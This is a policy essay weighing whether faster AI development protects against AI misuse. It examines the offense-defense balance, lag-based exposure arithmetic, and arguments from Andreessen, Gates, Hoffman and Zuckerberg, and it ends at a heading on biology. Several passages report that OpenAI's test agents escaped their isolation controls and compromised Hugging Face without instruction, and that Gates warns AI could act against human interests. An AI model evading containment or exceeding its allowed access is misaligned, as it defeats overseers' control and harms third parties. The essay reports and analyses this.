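# Whether faster AI progress is a sound answer to AI misuse

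## What the argument claims and what it depends on

AI misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud, fake media, hacking or work on weapons. Most proposals for dealing with it would restrict who may use a model, what a model will answer, or how quickly companies may build stronger ones. Some technologists and company leaders argue instead that better AI is the best protection against misuse, so society is safer when the technology advances quickly. This argument reached a wide audience in 2023, in replies to an open letter that asked developers to pause work on their strongest models. In 2026, Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* made a related case based on wide access and a balance of power.

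Both sides refer to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, point out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards fairly easily and that its developer can never recall the copies. The owner of a closed model, by contrast, can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, and fix a fault for everyone at once.

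The offense-defense balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. The phrase comes from military studies, where, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), it refers to how much each side must invest to win. Other writers use it for the damage an attack does, or for how hard an attack is to carry out. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews several of these meanings and doubts that a verdict for either side would be very useful, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense wherever it now stands. The case for speed depends on how faster progress changes the balance, rather than on which side it favors now, because a field can favor attackers today and still shift toward defenders as models improve.

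### Three things called acceleration

People who argue about "acceleration" often mean different things by it. Some mean making frontier models more capable sooner, some mean releasing models sooner or to more people, and some mean putting defenses in place sooner. In strict usage, only the first is acceleration. The second is faster release, and the third is faster defensive use.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows why the distinction matters. It traces harm through a series of steps in which a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and then the wider damage. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a new model to write phishing emails tailored to a company's staff, gets into the company's files, and sells an arms maker's secrets to a foreign state. Training and release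 decisions affect the first two steps, while defenses act on later ones. Hardly any of the defenses in this example require a better AI model. The company can hide its staff's contact details, teach employees to spot the emails, limit who may open sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones.

Project Glasswing separated the three activities in practice. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found and exploited software flaws far better than any public model. Anthropic gave a small group of large US organizations access for defensive work and withheld the model from general release. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without it, and found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Advocates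 of speed can cite this as proof that stronger models protect people, and advocates of restricted release can cite it as proof that withholding a model works. The result doesn't show which of them is right, because the stronger model and the restriction were introduced together.

Much of the policy debate concerns only one of the three, faster defensive use. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* calls for getting AI tools and guidance to critical infrastructure as soon as possible, but leaves open when the next model should arrive. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a temporary "defender's window" and urges governments to equip defenders while it lasts. The same document supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development without stopping it entirely. Supporting faster defensive use is therefore consistent with supporting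 slower frontier development.

### The four premises

For acceleration in the strict sense to be a sound answer to misuse, four things have to be true:

1. AI helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.
2. Progress at the frontier brings defensive tools sooner.
3. Slowing down restrains mainly the responsible developers.
4. Speed adds no larger danger of its own.

Advocates rarely lay the argument out this way, but it needs each premise. If AI favors defenders and the frontier supplies their tools, progress protects people. If only responsible developers would slow down, slowing down fails as an alternative. If speed is otherwise harmless, protection against criminals does not come with a worse danger. Each premise can also fail independently of the others. AI might favor defenders in software and attackers in biology, in which case the argument would hold only for software. If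 speed itself were dangerous enough, the argument would fail even where defenders were winning.

**AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers.** Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes this case for software. Defenders outnumber attackers and own far more computing hardware. They also control the code under attack, so they can check it with AI before shipping it. Skilled attackers can already break into any organization they choose, so AI adds less to what they can do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* weakens this last point by noting that more flaws exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If attackers are short of labor rather than skill, AI would help them by automating the work.

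A stronger model does not inherently favor attackers or defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six elements that shape whether AI does more to protect or to harm. They include raw capability, which raises the potential for both, and the way a model spreads. The balance may also change over time. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. The premise that defenders can keep up with attackers needs separate evidence in each field: whether software that detects fakes keeps up with software that makes them, whether vendors find flaws before intruders do, and whether medicine can respond as fast as someone can design a pathogen.

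**The frontier brings defensive tools sooner.** Here the advocates have a decent economic model behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. Bringing an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Let *p* be a model's performance, *i* the money spent on computing power to train it, and *f* the function that turns one into the other:

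*p* = *f*(*i*)

Better chips and better algorithms raise *f* every year. At a fixed level of performance *p*, the necessary spending falls, so more developers can reach that level (the access effect). At a fixed level of spending *i*, performance rises (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, and for a while they can build defenses with models that attackers lack. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, including biotechnology, may favor offense so heavily that even a superior model would not help defenders much.

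Mythos Preview supports the hopeful half of this premise. Anthropic did not train it to find software flaws; the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to Mosk. General progress therefore did produce a defensive tool, but one that can also be used for attack. Having the tool also does not by itself protect users. Mosk could see when vendors fixed a flaw but not whether users installed the fix. By October 2026, Lambert (2026) was describing an onslaught of critical flaws and emergency responders under strain in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, thinks defenders may fall behind because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer obstacles. Patching records, the time a vaccine takes to reach patients, and the rate at which platforms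 adopt labels for AI-made media all bear on this premise.

**Slowing down mainly restrains responsible developers.** Saxe argues that attackers already have capable open-weight models, can retrain them for hacking, and have little reason to use closed models whose owners are watching. Barry estimates how far open-weight models trail in that field in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But the premise combines rival states or companies, which may build their own frontier models while others hold back, with fraudsters, who wait for someone else to publish a model. Slowing the frontier delays the fraudsters' next tool, unless open-weight developers overtake the developers who slow down.

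Whether rivals would overtake is in dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can slow down without being overtaken because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a far longer slowdown but concedes to the advocates of speed that the American lead is too short for it. He thinks safety requires many years, much longer than that lead, so he considers an international agreement likely to be necessary. The most important evidence here is the details of pacing proposals, especially who would be bound and who could check compliance.

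**The argument assumes that speed adds no larger danger of its own.** Misuse is only one way AI can do harm. Faster development might produce more unintended actions, meaning harmful conduct by an AI system that no user or developer asked for. During cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI in 2026, AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Advocates of faster progress can cite part of this case in their favor, because Hugging Face, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, spotted the intruders almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. Economic models that weigh faster growth against a small chance of catastrophe also test the assumption, though less directly than incidents like this one.

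### The adaptation buffer

All four premises involve a race between the spread of a capability and the spread of protection against it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls the defenders' head start an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread. During this period, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

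Toner reaches this view by distinguishing two goals a government might have. If it wants to follow the frontier, it can watch a few enormous computing clusters. If it wants to restrict one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, the task gets harder because that ability requires less computing power every year, until the necessary model runs on a laptop. She compares this to an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less and less uranium, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that real nuclear controls were enormously costly and could be enforced only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner concludes that trying to lock a dangerous ability away forever would be ineffective and oppressive.

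That leaves the buffer, which she says can be lengthened in two ways. Developers can delay the spread by, for example, keeping a new model private for some months or years. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. That preparation includes teaching utilities about the attacks they will face, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks, and planning how to recover.

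Toner accepts that this might not work. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would shorten a buffer that everyone had planned around. She excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people have long experience of bad actors with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

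### How much exposure speed creates

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on two delays. The access lag is the time from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until it reaches people who would misuse it. The defense lag is the time from that first appearance until protection is widely in place. When the defense lag is longer, society is exposed for the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new generation of frontier models arrives every 12 months, each with one new dangerous capability. Criminals get hold of the capability 3 months after release, and protection against it is in place 9 months after release. Society is then exposed for 6 months in every 12.

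| Invented case | Months between generations | Access lag | Defense lag | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 3 | 9 | 6 months in 12 |
| Generations arrive twice as fast | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 months in 6 |
| Defense lag halves as well | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 months in 6 |
| Access lag halves as well | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 months in 6 |

If only the generations speed up, the second model appears in month 6 and criminals get its new capability in month 9, just as protection against the previous one arrives. The exposure never ends. Halve the defense lag too and things are better than at the start, with exposure down to a quarter of the time. But if access also speeds up, so that everything moves twice as fast, the share goes back to one half. Writing *D* for the defense lag, *A* for the access lag and *G* for the interval between generations, the share of time exposed is

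(*D* − *A*) / *G*

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. Multiply all three by the same number and the number cancels. What counts is how fast each process runs relative to the others, and "faster AI" on its own leaves the answer open.

Under this formula, the advocates' position requires defenders to move faster too. Acceleration shortens *G* and faster release shortens *A*, but only faster defensive use shortens *D*. If generations arrive every 6 months and criminals still get access after 3, defenders must cut their lag from 9 months to 6 just to keep exposure at half the time. Toner's two remedies are equally effective in this example. From the original starting point, exposure falls to 3 months in 12 whether defenders get 3 months' warning before the capability appears or criminals get access 3 months later.

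The formula measures only time, so three months of exposure to better phishing count the same as three months of exposure to a new pathogen. With generations every 3 months and the original lags, criminals would have two unprotected capabilities at any moment, but the share would still be one. The formula fits unintended actions worst, because they can begin inside the developer's own test systems, before any release. There is then no access lag to subtract, and exposure in the starting case would be 9 months in 12.

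## The 2023 call for a pause and the replies to it

The speed of AI progress became a public controversy in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, was dated March 22 and called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By March 29 more than 1,100 people had signed, Kahn (2023) reported, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. Not all of them agreed with every line, as the institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), and someone had maliciously added false names to the list.

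The Future of Life Institute described labs racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control, with nothing like the planning that such a change deserved. It asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilization, or let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". It did not want unelected tech leaders to decide these questions. It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

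Only the question about propaganda bears on misuse, and a pause in training would not have addressed it well. GPT-4 and every weaker model would have stayed in service, so a propagandist could have carried on as before. The pause would have delayed the next model, and its value against misuse would have depended on what people did with the extra months. The Future of Life Institute wanted to use them to build institutions. Its policy recommendations, reproduced by the blogger brontosaurusrex (2023) in *Future of life*, start with mandatory outside audits, regulation of access to computing power, and national AI agencies. The institute thought a pause was feasible because society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies.

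### Misuse as the one real risk

The fullest reply came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z published his *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. It addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, wreck society with hate speech and misinformation, abolish work, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismisses the first four but accepts the fifth. He has no doubt that AI will make the work of criminals, terrorists and hostile governments easier, but considers this close to a tautology, since people have used tools for good and harm since they first used fire and rocks.

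Marc Andreessen rules out a ban because AI is "math and code", which is far easier to get than a scarce material like plutonium. Anyone can learn it from free online courses or download an open-source version, he argues, and stopping it would take something like a world government watching every computer. He proposes two remedies instead. The first is the law, which already forbids hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank or making a bioweapon, and which governments can extend to any new abuse. The second is using AI to prevent crimes, because whatever makes it dangerous in the wrong hands also makes it powerful for people whose job is protection. He wants it used in cyberdefense, biological defense and the hunt for terrorists, and he expects a world full of AI to be much safer than the present one.

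The institute had asked for a pause, not a ban. "Math and code" describes published models well, along with the knowledge needed to build more. But frontier training also needs huge computing clusters, which, as Toner notes, a government can monitor. Andreessen's objection is therefore a strong argument against trying to restrict an ability that has already spread, but a much weaker one against delaying the next model.

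His reliance on existing law has a narrower problem, which is that punishment deters only people who fear arrest. Hostile governments, which he lists among the bad actors, mostly don't, and a trial after an engineered epidemic can't undo the deaths. He says himself that prevention should come first, so his argument depends mostly on defensive AI. He argues that attackers and defenders gain from the same capabilities and concludes that the world will be safer, but that follows only if defenders gain more, and he gives no reason to think they do.

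Andreessen's most concrete proposal is to counter fake people and fake videos with cryptographic signatures, which let a viewer check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. This does not need a stronger model, as the mathematics is decades older than GPT-4. It depends on adoption by camera makers, publishers and platforms, and a six-month halt in training would not have delayed any of them. Because this defensive measure could be adopted faster without accelerating AI progress, anyone who signed the open letter could have supported it.

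Signatures also don't address much of what worried the institute, because propaganda doesn't have to be forged and a ministry will sign its own falsehoods. Andreessen discusses misinformation separately, as one of the four fears he rejects, and objects mainly to the proposed remedy. He grants that every country bans some content, but he concludes from the fights over social media moderation that any system for suppressing false claims will grow until it censors opinion. That may be a good reason to distrust restrictions on what AI models can write, but it leaves the targets of machine-written propaganda with no defense except their own judgment.

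The argument for speed is mainly about competition with China. In the a16z essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all. He urges the United States to push AI through its economy as fast and as hard as it can, and says this is also the best way to offset the other real risks. A lead over China may have military or political value and might help against attacks by the Chinese state, but by itself it does nothing to stop an American fraudster who uses an American model.

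### Strong AI for the good guys

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, was more worried that only some developers would pause. "You definitely want the good guys to have strong A.I.," he told the broadcaster ABC in May 2023 (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). He thought the good guys would probably only hurt themselves if they paused while everyone else carried on. When the interviewer asked for a guarantee that the good guys would be the ones to develop stronger AI, Gates said only that they certainly wouldn't be if they were stopped.

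Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had compared the need for global AI rules to the need for nuclear treaties, agreed and also declined to sign the letter. He argued that Chinese developers would not stop if American ones did, and that outsiders would find it very hard to check.

This objection applies to a one-sided pause but not to one that binds everyone, if anyone can arrange one. The phrase "good guys" also lumps together the companies that build frontier models and the much larger number of people who would have to use those models for protection. An American company can own the best model in the world while a nearby hospital runs software with known security flaws.

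Gates set out the defensive case more fully that July in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He gave two reasons for guarded optimism about deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings made or altered with AI. First, people learn to be wary, as most email users eventually did after years of falling for the Nigerian prince scam. Second, AI can help identify fakes as well as create them. Intel had already built a detector, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on the problem. Gates expected a repeating cycle in which someone finds a way to detect fakes, someone else defeats it, and another person develops a response.

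Better AI may speed up both halves of this cycle, so only the record of actual detectors can show whether viewers end up less exposed. If anything, the Nigerian prince email scam supports allowing more time, because the public took years to learn to recognize it and a better model would not obviously make people learn faster.

In a later interview, Gates put more weight on identity than on detection. PC Gamer's *People can type misinformation into a word processor* quotes him as expecting people to want to spend most of their online time with others whose real-world identity they can trust. This idea is close to the signatures Andreessen proposed, and neither has to wait for a stronger model. PC Gamer raised the problem of who would verify people's identities.

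Gates took a firmer position on hacking in 2023. In the July post, quoted in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), he wrote that security teams in government and business need the most up-to-date tools, so nobody should try to keep people temporarily from "implementing new developments in A.I." Cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, he argued, and neither would people who wanted help with nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks, so the effort to stop them had to continue "at the same pace".

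Gates's wording is milder than Andreessen's. "Implementing" refers to putting AI to use, whereas the institute wanted to halt training. Security teams could have kept installing GPT-4 during the pause. To argue against the pause on these grounds, Gates would have needed to show that defenders' next tool required a model stronger than GPT-4, and that this model would help them more than it helped intruders. Keeping up "at the same pace" also doesn't mean going faster. He opposed a slowdown while recommending regulation, and pointed out that people had not banned cars but had adopted speed limits, licensing and drunk-driving laws.

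### Speed as the cure for its own problems

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also used a car analogy but drew a different lesson. In *We must shape the AI tools that will in turn shape us*, a Financial Times article that grew out of a graduation speech in Bologna, Hoffman (2023) advised readers to concentrate on the car itself and avoid both dreaming of spacefaring cars and dreading traffic jams. Of the three, he made the plainest case for acceleration. He wrote that the right response to the challenges of AI is to speed AI up, because "the faster we have it in our hands", the better people can solve their existing problems and any that the technology creates.

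He offers almost nothing further in support. Criminals do not appear in the article, and neither do the people who would have to build and install protections. Most of the remaining space goes to Filippo Brunelleschi, who began the dome of Florence cathedral in 1420 and invented a crane and mobile scaffolding in order to raise it without wooden reinforcement. The tools did make possible a building that older methods could not have produced. But gravity did not study the scaffolding and look for a way around it, as fraudsters and hackers study the defenses in front of them. They also have the new tool in their hands. (The dome took sixteen years, which is a slow pace by the standards of this debate.)

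A better argument is similar to Hoffman's. People discover a tool's faults by using it, so early use of weak models might expose their faults while mistakes still do little harm. His phrase about having the tool in our hands could be read this way. But this argument supports faster release rather than faster development. It might even favor longer intervals between generations, so that users could learn from one model before the next arrived.

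All three men had ties to the industry. Hoffman co-founded the AI company Inflection AI and was a partner at the investment firm Greylock, as the Financial Times disclosed. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Pringle. Andreessen says openly that he and his firm back AI engineers, yet he asks readers to discount the warnings of AI risk researchers because they are paid to worry. That standard would rule out nearly everyone in the dispute, so the arguments have to be judged on their content.

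### Gates in 2026

By August 2026 Gates sounded more pessimistic. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. In *Guest essay*, a shortened reprint, he explained that he had wished for faster innovation as long as he could remember, but that his feelings about AI were "more complicated". He would like the benefits to come quickly and the problems to come late, but since they are arriving together, he thinks society needs time to prepare. He was more pessimistic still in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, where he described the good effects as a bit slow and most of the bad ones as imminent.

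Much of his case for more time concerns work. He argues that the people who need the longest to adapt, such as an accounting worker whose employer brings in a bot, have the least time. Fortune (2026) reported that he had already urged people in January to use the year to prepare for the effect on jobs. He also worries that AI companions will stunt children's social development. These concerns are compatible with the view that AI helps defenders against criminals.

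On misuse, however, Gates reports that the best cybersecurity experts he knows are scared about the next few years, because attackers are gaining abilities "faster than the defenders can fix all the weaknesses". He no longer describes a cycle in which each side answers the other in turn. Criminals can use the same model as companies to find flaws, attacks are getting cheaper, and nobody has managed to separate the harmful ability from ordinary use. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that Gates takes the same view of biology, where he expects AI to bring new drugs and vaccines but also to make a deadly disease easier to design.

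In terms of the two delays, Gates claims that the access lag is now shorter than the defense lag. His evidence is thin because he relies on unnamed experts, but he describes a mechanism that researchers can check against records of flaws, attacks and repairs. In 2023, neither he nor Andreessen had offered a comparable mechanism to show that defenders would stay ahead.

He has also changed his mind about whether humans could lose control of AI, a danger that has little to do with criminals. In 2023, by Pringle's account, he dismissed fears that AI could take over the world. In the new essay he writes that AI systems already occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend. KRDO quotes him as warning that more powerful systems could begin to act against human interests and that "we could lose control". This warning calls into question an assumption behind his earlier case against a pause,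 that speed adds no larger danger of its own.

His August proposals do not include a pause. He wants new national institutions to coordinate AI policy and, as Axios reported, an international body modeled partly on nuclear inspections and aviation regulation. He would tax AI use and robots, and reserve some jobs for humans. TechSpot reports that he also wants tighter testing of systems that could help bioterrorists, with enforceable rules in place of voluntary promises. He writes that he would probably support a "credible plan" to slow the technology globally, but he does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it are too strong.

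Gates became more specific in an open letter to the incoming Congress on December 4. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that he would require companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. He would also ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards, which would rule out open-weight release above some level of capability. He endorsed recent proposals for restrictions and safety standards from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Yet the last of his seven recommendations, as listed in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026), is for stronger defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, with an AI-based early warning system.

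Gates has narrowed his earlier argument but not withdrawn it. He still wants defenders to have strong AI, and he can still object to a pause that binds only the good guys, since the slowdown he would support is global. But he is no longer confident that defenders will keep pace if nobody interferes, at least in software over the next few years. He also can no longer object in general to keeping people from new developments, because a ban on releasing certain models does that. He now favors faster defensive use and restricted release, and he would accept slower frontier development if the leading countries could agree to it.

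## Mark Zuckerberg's 2026 essay on spreading powerful AI widely

In August 2026, the same month Gates asked for more time to prepare, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the safest course is to give everyone the strongest AI as soon as possible. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. His 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. According to Battelle's *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026), The Wall Street Journal ran a shorter version as an op-ed on July 29, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

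Zuckerberg gives reasons why defenders would stay ahead, whereas the advocates of 2023 mostly just asserted it. His reasons rest on the principle that safety comes from a balance of power. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things, so many people should hold the technology and check one another. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he worries more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others raise. His remedies for misuse therefore have to avoid concentrating power, which rules out most plans that restrict strong models to a few trusted parties.

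### One person or everyone

Zuckerberg begins by arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better counsel. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but he argues that if everyone had it, every system would be more secure than today because the AI would harden and update them all.

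The claim about one person is hard to dispute, but the claim about everyone requires more than equality. Equal tools make the world safer only if they help the owner of a system more than the person breaking in. In court, both sides appear before a judge at an agreed time, so a case between equally good lawyers is decided on its merits. An intruder, by contrast, chooses the target and the moment, and the victim may not know about the attack while it is happening.

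Zuckerberg expects this because he thinks superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would leave few flaws for an intruder's AI to find. But he gives no date, and people could come to a lot of harm before then.

Zuckerberg also doesn't consider the options between giving powerful AI to one person and giving it to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organizations for defensive work, and a government could extend such a scheme to thousands of hospitals, utilities and software companies. Universal access may well be safer than a monopoly but more dangerous than this kind of limited access.

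### More computing power for defenders

Universal access would also equip criminals. Zuckerberg's answer is that defenders will have more computing power, an argument he made in a July 2024 letter that accompanied the release of Meta's Llama models. Time reported that he separated accidental harm, which he expected public scrutiny of open models to reduce, from deliberate harm. He argued that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors, as long as everyone had similar generations of models.

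In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg compares defending against AI misuse to policing. A free society lets people own tools that can do harm, but its police and military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, defenders can get better results from the same models by running them on more hardware, and in some cases they will also have better models.

How well spreading powerful AI widely protects against misuse depends on whether defenders can pool their effort. A software company can spend heavily on searching its own code for flaws and then send one fix to every customer. But much defensive work happens separately in each organization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have 1,000 times the computing power of a criminal gang, spread evenly over 10,000 organizations. Each organization then has a tenth of the gang's computing power, and the gang can use all of its own against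 one of them.

Critics raised related problems in 2024. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that AI-powered attacks are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources, and that some of the large actors are authoritarian states. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, by the information scholar Brendan Luyt, questions the assumption that "everyone" is a population that can simply be given access. A clinic with a free AI agent, for example, still needs someone who can act on its advice.

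Another difficulty is that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, as Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. This supports the claim that law-abiding organizations can outspend criminals, but it weakens the claim that wide access balances power, since a person who uses an agent on Meta's hardware has far less power than Meta.

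Zuckerberg himself describes how defenders could lose their advantage. He writes that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outmatch everyone else using a fraction of the world's hardware. He hopes that several labs will reach this stage at about the same time. He also wants companies such as Meta to build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of their computing power to people's own goals. But if efficiency can change that quickly, owning more hardware gives defenders a less reliable advantage than better weapons give the police.

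### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find flaws in them, harden them and upgrade to the latest version. He expects widely available AI models with strong hacking skills to improve security too.

Zuckerberg's example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents had broken into that July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms that the company investigated the break-in with an open-source model, GLM 5.2. The software blogger Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The episode is good evidence for giving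 defenders capable models, but it gives no reason to develop the next model faster, since the one that helped Hugging Face already existed.

The comparison with software security is older than Zuckerberg's essay. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that waiting was futile, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

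*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether this reasoning applies to AI. Publishing knowledge does little to help attackers who already have it, could easily discover it, or can't use it. It helps defenders a lot if they didn't already have it, if it leads many of them to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to distribute.

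Software flaws do well on these tests. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. On a website the repair takes effect at once. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gains little. (Whether repairs still reach users fast enough, now that AI finds so many flaws, is a separate matter.)

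Publishing other kinds of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. If scientists had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but done little to help them protect their own, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Biologists have the same problem with viruses that are hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV.

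Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like the master key than the software flaw, because it exploits social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every call would require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

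Zuckerberg has picked the field where the comparison with open-source software works best, but it is imperfect even there. People who read open-source code find flaws in that code, which its maintainers then repair, whereas a published model with hacking skills can find flaws in anybody's software, including old systems that nobody maintains. Easy upgrading doesn't help much either, because a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

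According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most benefits people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it. Published model weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model, which includes both hospital IT staff and fraud gangs.

Their analysis has limits that favor Zuckerberg. They call it preliminary and leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which take up much of his essay. They also wrote before AI models could repair much software. A model that writes good patches lets more people produce a solution, which is one of their conditions for publishing to help defenders. It does less to help the solution spread, which is their other condition.

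### Early access for government

For the near term, Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it technical staff. Government engineers could then find and fix flaws in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He also wants labs to commit significant resources to protecting infrastructure and to help police identify people who misuse their systems. He expects these measures to make release safer without slowing progress or delaying public access by much.

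This is the most useful of his proposals against misuse, because it gives defenders a head start. With the starting lags of 3 and 9 months from the earlier example, defenders would need 6 months' warning to close the gap. A checkpoint might not provide that much, because a dangerous skill may emerge only late in training. Faster training would shorten the warning further.

The proposal also makes access unequal, because the state would have a stronger model than its citizens for a while. Zuckerberg accepts that the state may need "some period of advantage". He disagrees with supporters of restricted release about how long the advantage should last and who should benefit from it, but agrees that it can be useful for some people to get a capability first.

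### Why he resists delay

Zuckerberg objects to delay mainly because of competition with China. He writes that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models race ahead, and he considers a two-month lead incredibly valuable.

But Zuckerberg's objection depends on how far ahead American labs are. He allows that they may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that taking more time to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions" in those cases. He therefore accepts that extra time can improve safety and doubts only that the United States usually has time to spare. Parrack thinks it does, because of its lead in computing power.

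Meta has also delayed a release when it saw a reason to. In September 2026, after Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg replied that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. In the essay, he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. Those criteria would be of little use if they could never delay a release. He rejects a common timetable, especially one that would bind American labs but not foreign ones.

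### An exception for biology

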